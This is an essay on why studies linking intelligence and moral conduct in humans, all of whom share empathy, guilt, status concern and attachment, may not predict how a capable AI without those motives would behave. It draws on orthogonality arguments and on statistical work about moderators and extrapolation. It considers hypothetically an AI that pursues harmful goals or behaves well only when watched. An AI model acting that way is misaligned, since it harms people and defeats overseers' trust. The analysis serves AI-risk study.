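# Shared human social motives and what studies of intelligence and morality cannot show

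## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Researchers in psychology, economics and criminology have long compared people's scores on intelligence tests with how those people treat others. Where they find a link, it tends to be modest, with higher scores going with better behaviour. For example, people with higher scores have fewer criminal convictions. Some people extend this pattern to machines, reasoning that because more intelligent people behave somewhat better, a machine far more intelligent than any person would behave better still.

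One objection to that inference is that nearly all the people in these studies feel empathy and guilt, care about their standing among others, and love particular people. A machine might have none of these motives. By comparing humans with one another, researchers can learn what more intelligence does in a creature that already has these motives, but it may have different effects in a mind without them.

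### Do people make this inference?

People do expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral. For *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British, and preregistered them all by filing their plans in advance. Four were pilots. In two of these, participants read an optimistic or pessimistic expert forecast about AI, or a description of one particular AI as more or less intelligent. In the other two, they read about an ordinary AI and then about a breakthrough that sharply raised either its intelligence or its morality. In all four, participants who read about greater intelligence expected greater morality. Myers and Everett point out that one pilot was flawed because the AI had shown its intelligence through vaccine research, so participants may have been responding to the good it did. The later studies dropped the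 vaccines.

In the first of the main studies, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. They read that experts had rated the agent extremely high or very low on either intelligence or morality. Participants who read that the agent was highly intelligent also rated it as more moral, whether it was the man or the machine. In the next study, 739 people read that the agent went from very low to superhuman intelligence, Tom by taking a pill and OmegaAI through an advance in machine learning. Ratings of morality rose again, by 0.89 of a point more for the machine than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

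Participants who rated a more intelligent agent as "more moral" might have meant only that it knows more about moral rules, which is probably true. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence covered knowing the norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair. They also told participants to take "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has, which should make it harder to infer good motives from intelligence.

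Participants still inferred morality from intelligence. In a study of 353 people, describing the agent as high or low in intelligence had a very large effect on ratings of its moral competence (a partial eta squared of 0.50, or roughly half of the variance not explained by other factors in the design) and a smaller but clear effect on ratings of its moral motivation (0.16). When 362 other people read about an agent before and after a boost to its intelligence, their ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the machine and 0.56 for the man. In the last study, 365 people directly estimated how much the boost would change the agent. They expected moral motivation to improve by about the same amount in the machine and the man.

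Perceived danger did not follow the same pattern. In the last study, people expected the more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous, while in the other studies perceived danger rose, fell or stayed the same. People seem readier to believe that a smarter machine means well than that it is safe. The ratings don't show why they believe this. Myers and Everett suggest that participants may be applying to machines a pattern they think holds among humans, which would be the disputed inference. But they did not test this directly, and the larger effects for machines don't fit the explanation well.

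### The terms

In studies of humans, intelligence means a score on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Writers on AI often use the word more broadly, to mean skill at reaching goals in many kinds of situation, whatever the goals are. A plainer word for AI systems is capability, which means how well a system performs tasks.

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits others, such as giving, helping, voting, or cooperating in an experimental game. The action counts as prosocial whatever the motive, even if a man gives to charity to impress his date. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Carpentry is a final goal for someone who learns it because he enjoys it, but not for someone who learns it only because she needs a table.

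The social motives at issue are four:

- **Empathy** makes one person's feelings matter to another. A passer-by winces when a child falls off a bicycle, and goes over to help. A con artist can work out what a victim feels without any of this.
- **Guilt** is distress at having wronged someone. A shopper keeps the extra ten pounds that a cashier handed over by mistake and thinks about it all evening.
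- **Concern for status** is wanting others to think well of oneself. A man who leaves the dishes in the sink at home washes up promptly at a friend's house. (Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, attributes much of this to a brain signal he calls Approval Reward.)
- **Attachment to particular others** is love or loyalty that does not transfer. A daughter drives three hours every weekend to see her father, and would not swap him for a more grateful old man.

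These four motives are the usual human reasons for caring what happens to other people or what they think, but none of them guarantees good conduct.

### The argument in four steps

1. Human studies of intelligence and conduct compare people who nearly all have the social motives.
2. How intelligence affects conduct may depend on those motives.
3. Some possible minds lack them.
4. So the relation between intelligence and conduct in humans does not show what intelligence does in those minds.

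A small example illustrates the second premise. Two people learn that an elderly neighbour can no longer manage her money. One is fond of her and will help her better the more intelligent he is. The other feels nothing for her and wants her savings, and greater intelligence makes him more likely to take them without anybody noticing. The same gain in intelligence therefore has opposite effects on how they treat her, depending on what each of them wants. The argument requires only that intelligence might work this way, and that nobody has ruled it out.

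The argument concludes that we cannot infer from the correlation between intelligence and morality in humans how a mind without human social motives would behave. Such a mind might be dangerous, harmless, or very helpful, for instance because its designers gave it some other goal that happens to serve people well. Pessimists who cite brilliant and cruel people face the same problem, because those examples are also human and are no better a guide to a different kind of mind.

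Critics can challenge any of the premises. If the social motives vary greatly between people, existing data may already contain something close to the missing comparison, which would weaken the first premise. The second premise fails if intelligence improves conduct without any social motive. The third is much less interesting if any sufficiently intelligent mind would develop moral motives by reasoning.

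### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The second premise draws on David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume held that people use reason to learn what is true and which means lead to which ends, while their passions (desires, aversions, sympathy) make them want one end rather than another. If Hume is right, a person who becomes better at reasoning becomes better at serving the passions she already has. The second premise is weaker than Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It is only that what intelligence does may depend on what else is in the mind.

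The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a related idea its modern name, the orthogonality thesis, in 2012. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. "Intelligence" has the wider sense here, and "orthogonal" means at right angles, like two axes on a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) and compared it with Hume's view. He preferred the term "final goals" because people tend to imagine something human when they read words like "ethics".

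Armstrong concedes that Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to become much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down cannot function at all. Apart from such cases, he argues, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. In one argument, he imagines an Oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Somebody could connect the Oracle to a simpler system with any goal. The simpler system would query the Oracle for the action that best serves its goal, and then take that action. Together the two would make a highly intelligent agent with that goal. So anyone who thinks that great intelligence guarantees good goals has to make the strong claim that nobody could ever build an Oracle.

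*Orthogonality*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the danger of superintelligent AI, gives a more everyday version of the argument. A person who badly needed the money could work out how to manufacture vast numbers of tiny titanium cubes. Another mind could run the same calculations, act directly on the answer, and make cubes for no further reason. Such a mind might understand morality very well and "could ace a written exam on ethics", but this would have no bearing on what it did next.

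The argument about human studies needs fairly little of the orthogonality thesis. Its third premise requires only that some capable mind could lack four particular motives, while the thesis covers nearly every possible goal. The thesis concerns which minds could exist and doesn't address how likely they are. As Myers and Everett note, it is compatible with a real correlation between intelligence and good values among the minds that do exist. A stronger form, which Yudkowsky sets out in a reference article, holds that pursuing a given goal adds no difficulty to building an intelligent agent beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. The argument about human studies doesn't need this stronger form.

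In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson disputes how far the orthogonality thesis holds in practice. He accepts that a vast intellect could care about nothing except paperclips, but thinks it would normally take some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. At most, he writes, he believes in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He draws his evidence from human history, arguing that education has improved people's goals as well as their means, widened their empathy and helped to end slavery. He also argues that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted the better scientists and philosophers, and won partly for that reason.

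This is a careful version of the disputed inference, and the four-step argument replies to it directly. If Aaronson is right about the history, education widened the empathy of creatures who already had some. His examples don't show whether it would do anything comparable for a mind with none, though he can surely reply that nobody has shown the opposite either. Armstrong's own opening examples have the same weakness. He notes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton) and worse, and takes this as a hint that intelligence has little influence on ethics. It is only a hint, because all of those scientists were human.

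### The things everyone forgets to mention

The idea behind the first premise comes from Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the 2008 Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that when something is universal enough, people "take it for granted to the point of forgetting it exists." For example, anthropologists don't excitedly report that the members of a newly discovered tribe breathe air and tell each other stories. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, a 2008 blog post, he added that nobody checks a room for oxygen before walking in. He gave an evolutionary reason for expecting the whole species to share complex mental machinery, but commenters on the post disputed it.

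Yudkowsky's chapter maps the space of all possible minds, with every human being inside one tiny circle in a corner. People who have only ever dealt with human minds will mistake features of those minds for features of minds in general. His example is the pulp magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked what a giant insect would find attractive. An artist who did ask might answer that an advanced insect would see the merits of soft skin and re-engineer itself to like it, but an insect that likes exoskeletons has no obvious reason to want that change. Likewise, anyone who expects a machine without empathy to notice the lack and correct it has to explain why the machine would want to.

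Yudkowsky was writing about how people imagine AI, not about studies of intelligence and conduct. His argument also applies to those studies, because they compare individuals and so cannot show what all the individuals share.

He also made the separate point that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between humans and other animals, likening them to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants". On that view, human studies cover only a small part of the possible range of intelligence, which alone makes it risky to extend their results to a superhuman machine. The argument about social motives does not depend on range and would apply equally to a machine no more intelligent than the average person.

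### The challenge from the human correlation

Users of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about AI risk has taken place, have argued over whether orthogonality holds even roughly among humans. Some thought ordinary life made it obvious that smarter people are nicer, while others saw little connection. One contributor reported that general cognitive ability is mostly uncorrelated with personality, so smarter people are not more compassionate, though they do have fewer criminal convictions. Another came close to the four-step argument by saying that the answer hardly mattered for AI. Humans take up a very small region in the space of possible minds, this contributor reasoned, so a correlation among them would reflect how they happen to be spread over that region.

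In the sharpest exchange, a defender of the thesis observed that larger rockets blow up less often than small ones, yet nobody should slap together a rocket a hundred times the size of a Saturn V and trust it to be safe. The critic replied, reasonably, that large rockets are safer because a failure costs more, so their builders spend more on testing. That explains both the correlation and why it would not protect an untested giant. Nobody had offered a similar explanation for human brains. The critic said that if orthogonality is true of artificial minds, its defenders need to explain why it seems not to be true of people.

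The four-step argument doesn't strictly need to explain why the relation between intelligence and morality in humans would depend on social motives. It claims only that the relation *may* depend on them, and a person can point out a gap in the evidence without knowing what would fill it. But the critic is right that an explanation matters, because the more plausible it is, the more seriously anyone should take the gap. One possible explanation is that people mostly want to get along with others, to be thought well of and to look after those they love, and intelligence helps them do so. If smarter people really are no more compassionate, that fits quite well, since their extra intelligence would help them act on their motives without changing those motives much.

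Contributors to the exchange offered other explanations that are less favorable to the argument. Smarter people may get caught less, in which case there is less good conduct to explain. Or they may commit fewer crimes because they can earn a decent living honestly and can find complicated, honest solutions to problems that others would solve by theft. This second explanation doesn't involve guilt or empathy. If it is right, it should apply to any mind that finds honesty the better way to get what it wants, with or without the social motives. It would give no reason to expect honesty from a mind that could take what it wanted without consequences to itself.

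## Why can a study not detect the effect of something everyone has?

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose imagined a population in which everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day. Doctors there could compare lung cancer patients with healthy people, or follow a large group for decades, but they would never discover that smoking causes the disease, because the sick and the healthy would have smoked the same amount. They would conclude that lung cancer was genetic. Rose added that in one sense they would be right, because where everyone smokes, only differences in susceptibility determine who falls ill. Real doctors discovered the link partly because the populations they studied contained about as many non-smokers as smokers.

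Rose also gave a real example. In Scotland, local death rates from heart and circulatory disease show no relation to the softness of the water, because all Scottish water is soft. Across the whole United Kingdom, where water varies far more, harder water goes with fewer of these deaths, with a correlation of −0.67. Rose called the harm from soft water only a possibility, but a study within Scotland could not have suggested it.

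The doctors in Rose's imaginary population could also make a second mistake, which he did not discuss. Suppose the susceptible people have a gene that makes their lungs slow to clear tobacco tar. The doctors correctly measure how much the gene raises the risk of cancer, then warn a country of non-smokers that carriers of the gene are in grave danger. The warning is wrong because the gene does little harm to lungs without tar. Studies of intelligence and conduct could lead to the same mistake, with intelligence in place of the gene and the social motives in place of smoking.

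### Moderators and mediators

A moderator is a factor that changes the strength or direction of the relation between two others. Smoking moderates the effect of the tar gene, because the gene matters much more in smokers. A mediator is a factor through which one thing affects another. If a different gene caused cancer by making people crave nicotine, smoking would be the mediator.

The social motives could be either a moderator or a mediator. They are a moderator if intelligence makes a fond neighbour more helpful and a greedy one more dangerous. They are a mediator if intelligent people imagine other lives more vividly, feel more empathy as a result, and so treat others better. Aaronson's claim that education widened people's empathy treats empathy as a mediator. If everyone had these motives to exactly the same degree, more intelligent people could not have more of them, so mediation could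 not explain why they behave better, although moderation still could.

A simple model makes this precise:

*M* = *a* + *bI* + *cS* + *dIS*

Here *M* is a moral outcome, such as a score for honest conduct, and *I* is intelligence, measured from the human average. *S* is the strength of the social motives, from 0 for a mind that has none to 1 for an ordinary human. Combining four motives into one number is crude, but it doesn't affect the argument. The slope is the change in *M* associated with a one-unit increase in *I*. In a mind with no social motives, the slope is *b*. The slope changes by *d* as *S* goes from 0 to 1, so the motives are a moderator whenever *d* is not zero.

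Now let every person in a study have *S* = 1. The model becomes

*M* = (*a* + *c*) + (*b* + *d*)*I*

and the slope that researchers observe is *b* + *d*. A bigger sample will give them a more exact figure for the sum, but it won't help them to divide the sum into its parts, just as weighing a packed suitcase a thousand times won't reveal how much of the weight is suitcase. Suppose, to invent a figure, that they observe a slope of 0.3. Each of the following pairs fits their data perfectly:

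| *b* | *d* | Slope in humans (*S* = 1) | Slope without the motives (*S* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

If the first pair is true, intelligence improves conduct with or without the motives. If the second is true, it improves conduct only by serving the motives, so it makes no difference in a mind that lacks them. If the third is true, it makes such a mind behave worse. Not every pair that fits suggests danger. The pair (0.5, −0.2) fits just as well, and would be true if kind people behaved decently however clever they were, while unfeeling people needed intelligence to see that behaving decently is in their interest.

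In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim (2014) call a question identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and predict the same data must also give the same answer. The models in the table make the same predictions for every human being who could enter a study but give different slopes at *S* = 0, so that slope is not identifiable.

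Researchers also cannot tell how well a mind without the motives would behave at any given level of intelligence, because they observe only the sum *a* + *c*. Suppose that an average person scores 5 for conduct, with *a* = 1, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0. Intelligence then improves conduct by 0.3 points per unit, with or without the motives. But a mind without them would score 4 points lower than the average person at the same intelligence, and would need more than 13 extra units of intelligence to behave as well. So knowing that the human slope applies to such a mind would not be enough to show that it is safe.

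### When the motives vary a little

People differ in how much empathy or guilt they feel, so *S* is not strictly constant. Researchers can use this variation to estimate how the slope changes as the motives get weaker, then extend the trend to a mind without them. This helps less the further they have to extend the trend beyond the data.

Take another set of invented numbers. A mind with *S* = 0 lies five standard deviations below the human mean for social motives. Among people with average motives, the slope is 0.30, with a standard error of 0.02. For each standard deviation by which the motives get stronger, the slope rises by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.03. If the trend is a straight line and the errors in the two estimates are independent, then at *S* = 0:

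- projected slope = 0.30 − (5 × 0.04) = 0.10
- standard error = √(0.02² + (5 × 0.03)²) ≈ 0.15
- 95% interval = 0.10 ± (1.96 × 0.15), or about −0.20 to 0.40

The researchers know the slope to within 0.04 either way at the human mean, but they cannot say whether intelligence makes conduct better or worse five standard deviations below the mean. Almost all the added uncertainty comes from the estimate of how the slope changes, because the projection multiplies that estimate's error by five.

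Most researchers with these results would probably never make the projection. The estimated change of 0.04 has a 95% interval of about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero, so they would report no significant interaction and drop the term from the model. Dropping the term assumes that the interaction is exactly zero. Anyone who then applied the simpler model to a mind without social motives would predict a slope of 0.30, plus or minus 0.04, and most of that precision would come from the assumption.

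Unlike in the constant case, more data would help here. With a hundred times as many participants, the standard errors would shrink to a tenth, and the interval at *S* = 0 would run from about 0.07 to 0.13. The estimate would then depend almost entirely on the assumption that the trend is a straight line. Suppose the trend has a slight bend that lowers the slope by 0.01 at one standard deviation from the mean, and that this reduction grows with the square of the distance. The bend would be very hard to notice near the mean, where most people are, but at five standard deviations it would lower the slope by 0.25, from 0.10 to −0.15. If the motives follow a bell curve, only about one person in three and a half million is that far below the mean, so an ordinary sample would contain nobody far enough out to reveal the bend.

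The distance of five standard deviations is also a guess, because empathy questionnaires have no true zero. A low score may only mean less empathy than other people have. If the zero point lies ten standard deviations down, the same data give a projected slope of −0.10, with an interval from about −0.69 to 0.49.

### Variation and causes

Geneticists ran into the same problem in the twentieth century. They often divided the variation in a trait into a share that went with genes and a share that went with environment, and many of them took the shares as a measure of how much each cause mattered. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, Richard Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006) objected that how much variation goes with a cause and how much that cause matters are different questions. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each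 has laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare their contributions by volume. Genes and environment usually work together in the second way, and so do intelligence and the social motives if *d* is not zero.

Lewontin pointed out that genes may account for little of the variation in a trait either because they hardly influence it or because they influence it strongly but are the same in everybody. An analysis of variance gives the same result in both cases. He called such an analysis "local" because it depends on which genes and environments occur in the population at the time. His evidence included 1940s data from Dobzhansky and Spassky, who had raised fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at three temperatures. A few versions were bad for survival at every temperature. For most, survival changed with temperature in different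 ways, so which of two versions did better could depend on the temperature. An experimenter who tested the chromosomes only at 21°C could have ranked them quite accurately for that temperature, but the ranking might not have held at others.

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), J. L. Mackie argues that the question "What causes influenza?" is incomplete because it does not specify which cases are being compared. If someone wants to know what distinguishes people who catch influenza from people who do not, the virus is a good answer. If they want to know why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, it is not, because everyone being compared was exposed. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. When psychologists ask why some people treat others better than their neighbours do, the field is human beings, all of whom have the social motives. Someone who asks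 why some *minds* treat people better than other minds do is using a different field, so an answer to the psychologists' question may not answer theirs.

Kenneth Waters (2007) argued in *Causes that Make a Difference* that the distinction between causes and background conditions is more than a matter of what interests people. He defined an actual difference maker as a cause that actually varies in a given population and whose variation accounts for some of the variation in the effect. For example, the sun's ultraviolet output damages skin, but it is the same for everybody, so it doesn't account for any of the differences between people's skin. Sunscreen use varies and does account for some of them. Similarly, intelligence might be an actual difference maker for human conduct, while the social motives might not be, even though they are just as necessary.

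This distinction depends on the choice of population, however. Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, replied to Waters with one of Waters's own examples, an experiment in which a single gene accounted for all the variation in the eye colour of some fruit flies. The flies also needed a certain protein to get their eye colour. The gene, rather than the protein, counted as the difference maker only because the experimenters used flies that varied in the gene but all had the protein. Researchers who study only human beings make a similar choice, usually because they have no alternative.

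A factor that everyone shares can still contribute to the differences between people. Ward (2023), in *Explaining Individual Differences*, shows this with the photograph of a dress that people argued about online in 2015. Some people saw a blue dress with black lace and others a white dress with gold lace. Those who took the dress to be in shadow tended to see white and gold, while those who took it to be in direct light tended to see blue and black. The photograph's colours were the same for everyone, but when Gegenfurtner and colleagues shifted them, turning the bluish parts pinkish and the yellowish parts greenish, the disagreement almost disappeared. People's assumptions about the light had divided them only because the colours were unusually ambiguous. The social motives may have a similar role, as in the second row of the table, where intelligence makes a difference to conduct only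 because the motives are there. Gegenfurtner and colleagues discovered the role of the photograph's colours by changing them, but guilt is much harder to change.

### Carrying a result to another population

Scientists do apply results to people they have not studied, and often they are right to. Pearl and Bareinboim set out conditions under which this is legitimate. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If age is the only relevant difference, they can use this formula:

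P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*), summed over every value of *z*

The starred terms refer to New York and the others to Los Angeles. The expression do(*x*) means that researchers set the treatment themselves instead of observing who takes it. The letter *y* is the outcome and *z* is age. Researchers take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and average these effects using New York's mix of ages. Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and 30 in the old. If half of Los Angeles is old, the average effect there is 20 points. If four-fifths of New York is old, the average effect there is 26.

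The formula works only if two conditions hold. First, once the researchers have adjusted for *z*, no other difference between the populations can affect the outcome. Second, every value of *z* that occurs in the new population must also occur in the study, which statisticians call positivity. When the new population is a mind without social motives, *z* takes a single value, *S* = 0. The sum then reduces to one term, the effect of intelligence at *S* = 0, which the human studies lack.

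The first condition may be even harder to meet. In Pearl and Bareinboim's method, researchers draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose workings might differ between the two populations. Each mark limits which findings they can carry over from one population to the other, and if every variable is marked, they can carry over none. A machine might differ from a human being in how it learns, what it remembers, and whether it can get tired or die, among other ways. So even with a perfect estimate of the slope in people without empathy, researchers would still have to argue that the machine resembled those people in every other way that matters.

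Mediators need different treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim consider a drug that acts on a disease partly through a biological marker such as cholesterol. To predict the drug's effect in a new population, researchers have to know how the drug changes the marker there. Similarly, if intelligence improves human conduct partly by strengthening empathy, predicting its effect in another kind of mind requires knowing whether it would strengthen empathy there too. All of this assumes that the original study measured a causal effect. Nobody assigns intelligence to people at random, so the association between intelligence and conduct in humans may partly reflect things that tend to accompany intelligence, such as a comfortable upbringing.

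*Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) illustrates missing positivity with data from a real trial of two text messages about testing for sexually transmitted infections. One message offered a kit for patients to order online and use themselves, and the other pointed them to a walk-in clinic. The researchers deleted all the women from the trial data and tried to predict the effect of the messages at a simulated clinic with 1,000 patients, 57% of them women. Among the 1,016 men who remained, 53% of those offered the kit took a test within six weeks, compared with 21% of the others. The researchers could check their predictions because they still had the women's results.

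One option was to answer the question for men only, which would leave the clinic without advice for most of its patients. Another was to ignore gender, which, as Zivich and colleagues note, assumes that the messages have the same effect on women as on men (*d* = 0 in the notation above). They proposed estimating the effect in men from the trial and adding a model of how women differ, based on outside evidence such as other studies or expert opinion, with a range that reflects the uncertainty. They argue that this takes weaker assumptions than ignoring gender, which is the special case where the added model always contributes zero. With a well-chosen model of the difference, their method recovered the right answer, and neither of the simpler options did.

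Many other studies have included women, so there is outside evidence to draw on. There is much less evidence about capable minds without social motives, which makes the conduct of unfamiliar minds harder to predict. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) extends the method to factors that vary by degree, as the social motives do, but it also relies on outside knowledge for the range the study does not cover.

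### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel described a problem with getting such outside knowledge, which he called the extrapolator's circle. In the book *Across the Boundaries*, which Sean Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Steel considers scientists who study rats to find out what a chemical does to people. They need some reason to think that rats are like people in the relevant way. To be sure of that, it seems, they would have to know what the chemical does to people, in which case they wouldn't need the rats. Trott observes that if scientists simply assumed a result carries over unless they had a specific reason to doubt it, they could extrapolate most freely when they knew least, because they would have no specific reasons for doubt.

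Steel replied that scientists can often learn enough about the target without learning everything about it. They break the process into stages in the animal, work out which stages are most likely to differ between the two species in a way that matters, and compare the species at those stages. He called this comparative process tracing. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. Scientists could not ethically feed it to people to see which animal they resembled, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process it. All three were similar in the first phase of metabolism. In the second, mice were extremely good at making the poison harmless, but rats and humans were not. Scientists also found that the poison caused the same kind of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, although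 they had not observed the whole process in a person.

Researchers could try the same with intelligence and conduct. To help a stranger, a person has to notice that he is in trouble, work out what would help, want to help, and carry out a plan. Intelligence contributes to noticing the trouble, working out what would help, and planning, and a capable mind of another kind might do all three in much the same way. The two kinds of mind are most likely to differ in wanting to help. Researchers can therefore focus on that stage, although it is the hardest one to observe.

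When earlier stages of a process are hidden, Steel's method checks later ones, on the principle that an earlier difference must show up later. This principle holds for aflatoxin, since a body that fails to make the poison harmless ends up with damaged DNA, but it fails for motives, because different motives can lead to the same behavior. A shop assistant who loves honesty and one who fears the security camera both leave the till alone, so counting the money can't tell them apart. An employer would have to see what they do when the camera is off, or have some more direct evidence of their motives. Partial knowledge can break the circle here only if it includes knowledge of that kind.

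### When is a constant harmless?

A sceptic could object that this argument rules out too much, because every study of human beings holds countless things constant. All the participants breathe oxygen and live on Earth, for example. If a constant were enough to block an inference, nobody could apply a result beyond the sample that produced it, and Pearl and Bareinboim themselves remark that science would then come to a standstill.

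A factor that everyone in a study shares can make the result misleading about a new case only if the new case lacks that factor and the factor changes the effect in question. Human honesty requires oxygen, which a machine does not breathe, but nobody has suggested how breathing would determine whether intelligence helps or harms people. Social motives could do so in an obvious way, because an agent uses its intelligence to pursue whatever it wants. This is a reason not to assume that *d* is zero, though it does not prove that *d* differs from zero.

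If *d* is zero, the human slope applies unchanged to a mind without the motives. A weaker condition is enough for many purposes. The sign of *b*, for example, is enough to tell whether intelligence makes such a mind better or worse. If *b* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1, the motives strengthen the effect of intelligence, but intelligence still makes a mind without them better.

Whether *d* is zero can also depend on the scale. Suppose a gain in intelligence halves the rate of theft both among people with strong social motives, from 10 in a hundred to 5, and among people with weak ones, from 40 to 20. There is no interaction in percentage terms, but the absolute reduction is four times as large in the second group. Researchers can remove this kind of interaction by changing the scale. The kind that matters most here, in which intelligence would reduce theft in one group and increase it in the other,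 would remain on any scale that ranks more theft above less.

The most direct evidence that the constant is harmless would be a similar slope in people whose social motives are very weak or absent. A similar slope among people with slightly more and slightly less empathy than average would be much weaker evidence. Researchers often test for an interaction, find a small one, and then assume there is none. Lewontin thought this reasoning partly circular, because a study within a narrow range will usually severely underestimate the interaction over the whole range. In one of his diagrams, two genotypes respond to temperature along curves of the same shape, with one curve shifted sideways. An analysis of variance would find almost no interaction at temperatures on just one side of the point where the curves cross, but it would find almost only interaction over the full range.

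Evidence about how intelligence improves conduct could also help. If more intelligent people behave better only because they benefit more from honesty, as some LessWrong users suggested, the slope found in humans should carry over to any mind that faces similar consequences. Researchers can test this explanation in humans, because it predicts that the slope will shrink towards zero when participants are certain that nobody will find out what they did. If more intelligent participants still behaved better in secret, with nothing to gain by it, self-interest could not be the whole explanation, and the motives that everyone in the study shares would again be a likely part of it.

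## Are the social motives really shared, and how much do they vary?

The four-step argument starts from the premise that nearly everyone in studies of intelligence and conduct has the social motives. Personal experience is limited evidence for this, though it would probably persuade most people. Few people know anyone from a distant society, and a person who feels no guilt has good reason to hide it. Genetics and studies of infants and adults in many countries provide better evidence.

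### Why a species would share complex machinery

Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, set out the genetic case for a universal human nature in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They define an adaptation as a feature that natural selection built because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Complex adaptations need many genes working together. The womb, the milk glands and the hormones that regulate them, for example, require thousands. Tooby and Cosmides expect much of the mind to be similarly intricate, because even a task that feels effortless, such as seeing an object, takes many steps that depend on one another.

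Parts that depend on one another cannot vary freely. A mechanic can fit a radiator hose of any colour, but one of a different width will make the engine fail unless he changes other parts to match. Random mutations almost never change many parts at once so that they still fit together.

Sexual reproduction makes this harder, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. Suppose that a mechanism for guilt needs ten genes, that half the population carries each one, and that people who carry one are no more likely to carry another. The chance that a person has all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. A mother who has one copy of each is also unlikely to pass on the full set. If the genes lie far apart, each child has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten from her, and otherwise must get the missing ones from the father.

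The genes have to be very common before most people have a working mechanism:

| Share of people carrying each gene | People with all 10 genes | People with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost nobody |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Selection favours a gene only if it does some good, and each gene for a complex mechanism does little good without the others. Tooby and Cosmides therefore conclude that such a mechanism can evolve only if nearly everyone ends up with the genes for it.

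*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* describes how such a mechanism could start to evolve. One gene is useful by itself and spreads widely. A second gene that depends on the first then becomes useful and spreads too. One commenter objected that the second gene can start to spread when only a fifth of the population has the first, provided the second does no harm without it. That seems right, but it changes the order of events more than the outcome, because both genes keep spreading.

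Men and women have different complex organs, but Tooby and Cosmides point out that both sexes carry nearly all the genes for both sets, and that a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. A similar switch could in principle turn guilt off in a minority of people. It might persist through frequency-dependent selection, if unfeeling people prospered while they were rare and had many trusting neighbours to exploit, but did badly once they were common. Psychopathy, the extreme of the variation, is the obvious candidate. Tooby and Cosmides accepted the possibility, but in 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met their standards of evidence for it. They also thought that evolution would usually favour people who could adjust to their surroundings over people whose strategy was fixed at conception.

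### Differences in degree

This argument allows for differences in degree. Virtually everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size and shape. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for aggression but that genes make it easier to trigger in some people. Guilt might work the same way, so that one person feels guilty over a white lie and another only after ruining a friend.

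Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Like Lewontin's analysis of variance, it does not measure the effect of causes that everyone shares. If empathy were highly heritable, that would show that genes affect how much empathy people have, but not that some people lack the mechanism for it.

Tooby and Cosmides suggest that parasites are one reason selection has not removed these differences. A germ that has adapted to one person's proteins can easily infect anyone else who has the same ones, so it helps to differ biochemically from one's neighbours. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The residents can live the same way in all three, but termites can eat only the wooden one. In the brain, such biochemical variety would have small side effects on almost every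 trait.

The argument does not establish that social motives are shared, because it applies only to complex adaptations, and genetics alone cannot show that guilt is one. Nearly every adult in Norway can read, even though natural selection did not build a mechanism for reading. If children learn guilt from their parents, much as they learn to read, the argument gives no reason to expect guilt in every society. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* lists six emotions that people seem to experience in every known culture (joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise), but the list includes none of the four social motives.

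People can also have a mechanism without having the motive. In one of Tooby and Cosmides's examples, everyone has the machinery for sexual jealousy, but a man whose partner never gives him cause may never feel it. They also suggest that early experience can set such mechanisms for life, so that a child who suffers violence becomes more ready to use it. A study of conduct holds a motive constant only if the participants have it, and genetic evidence cannot show whether they do.

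### Attachment

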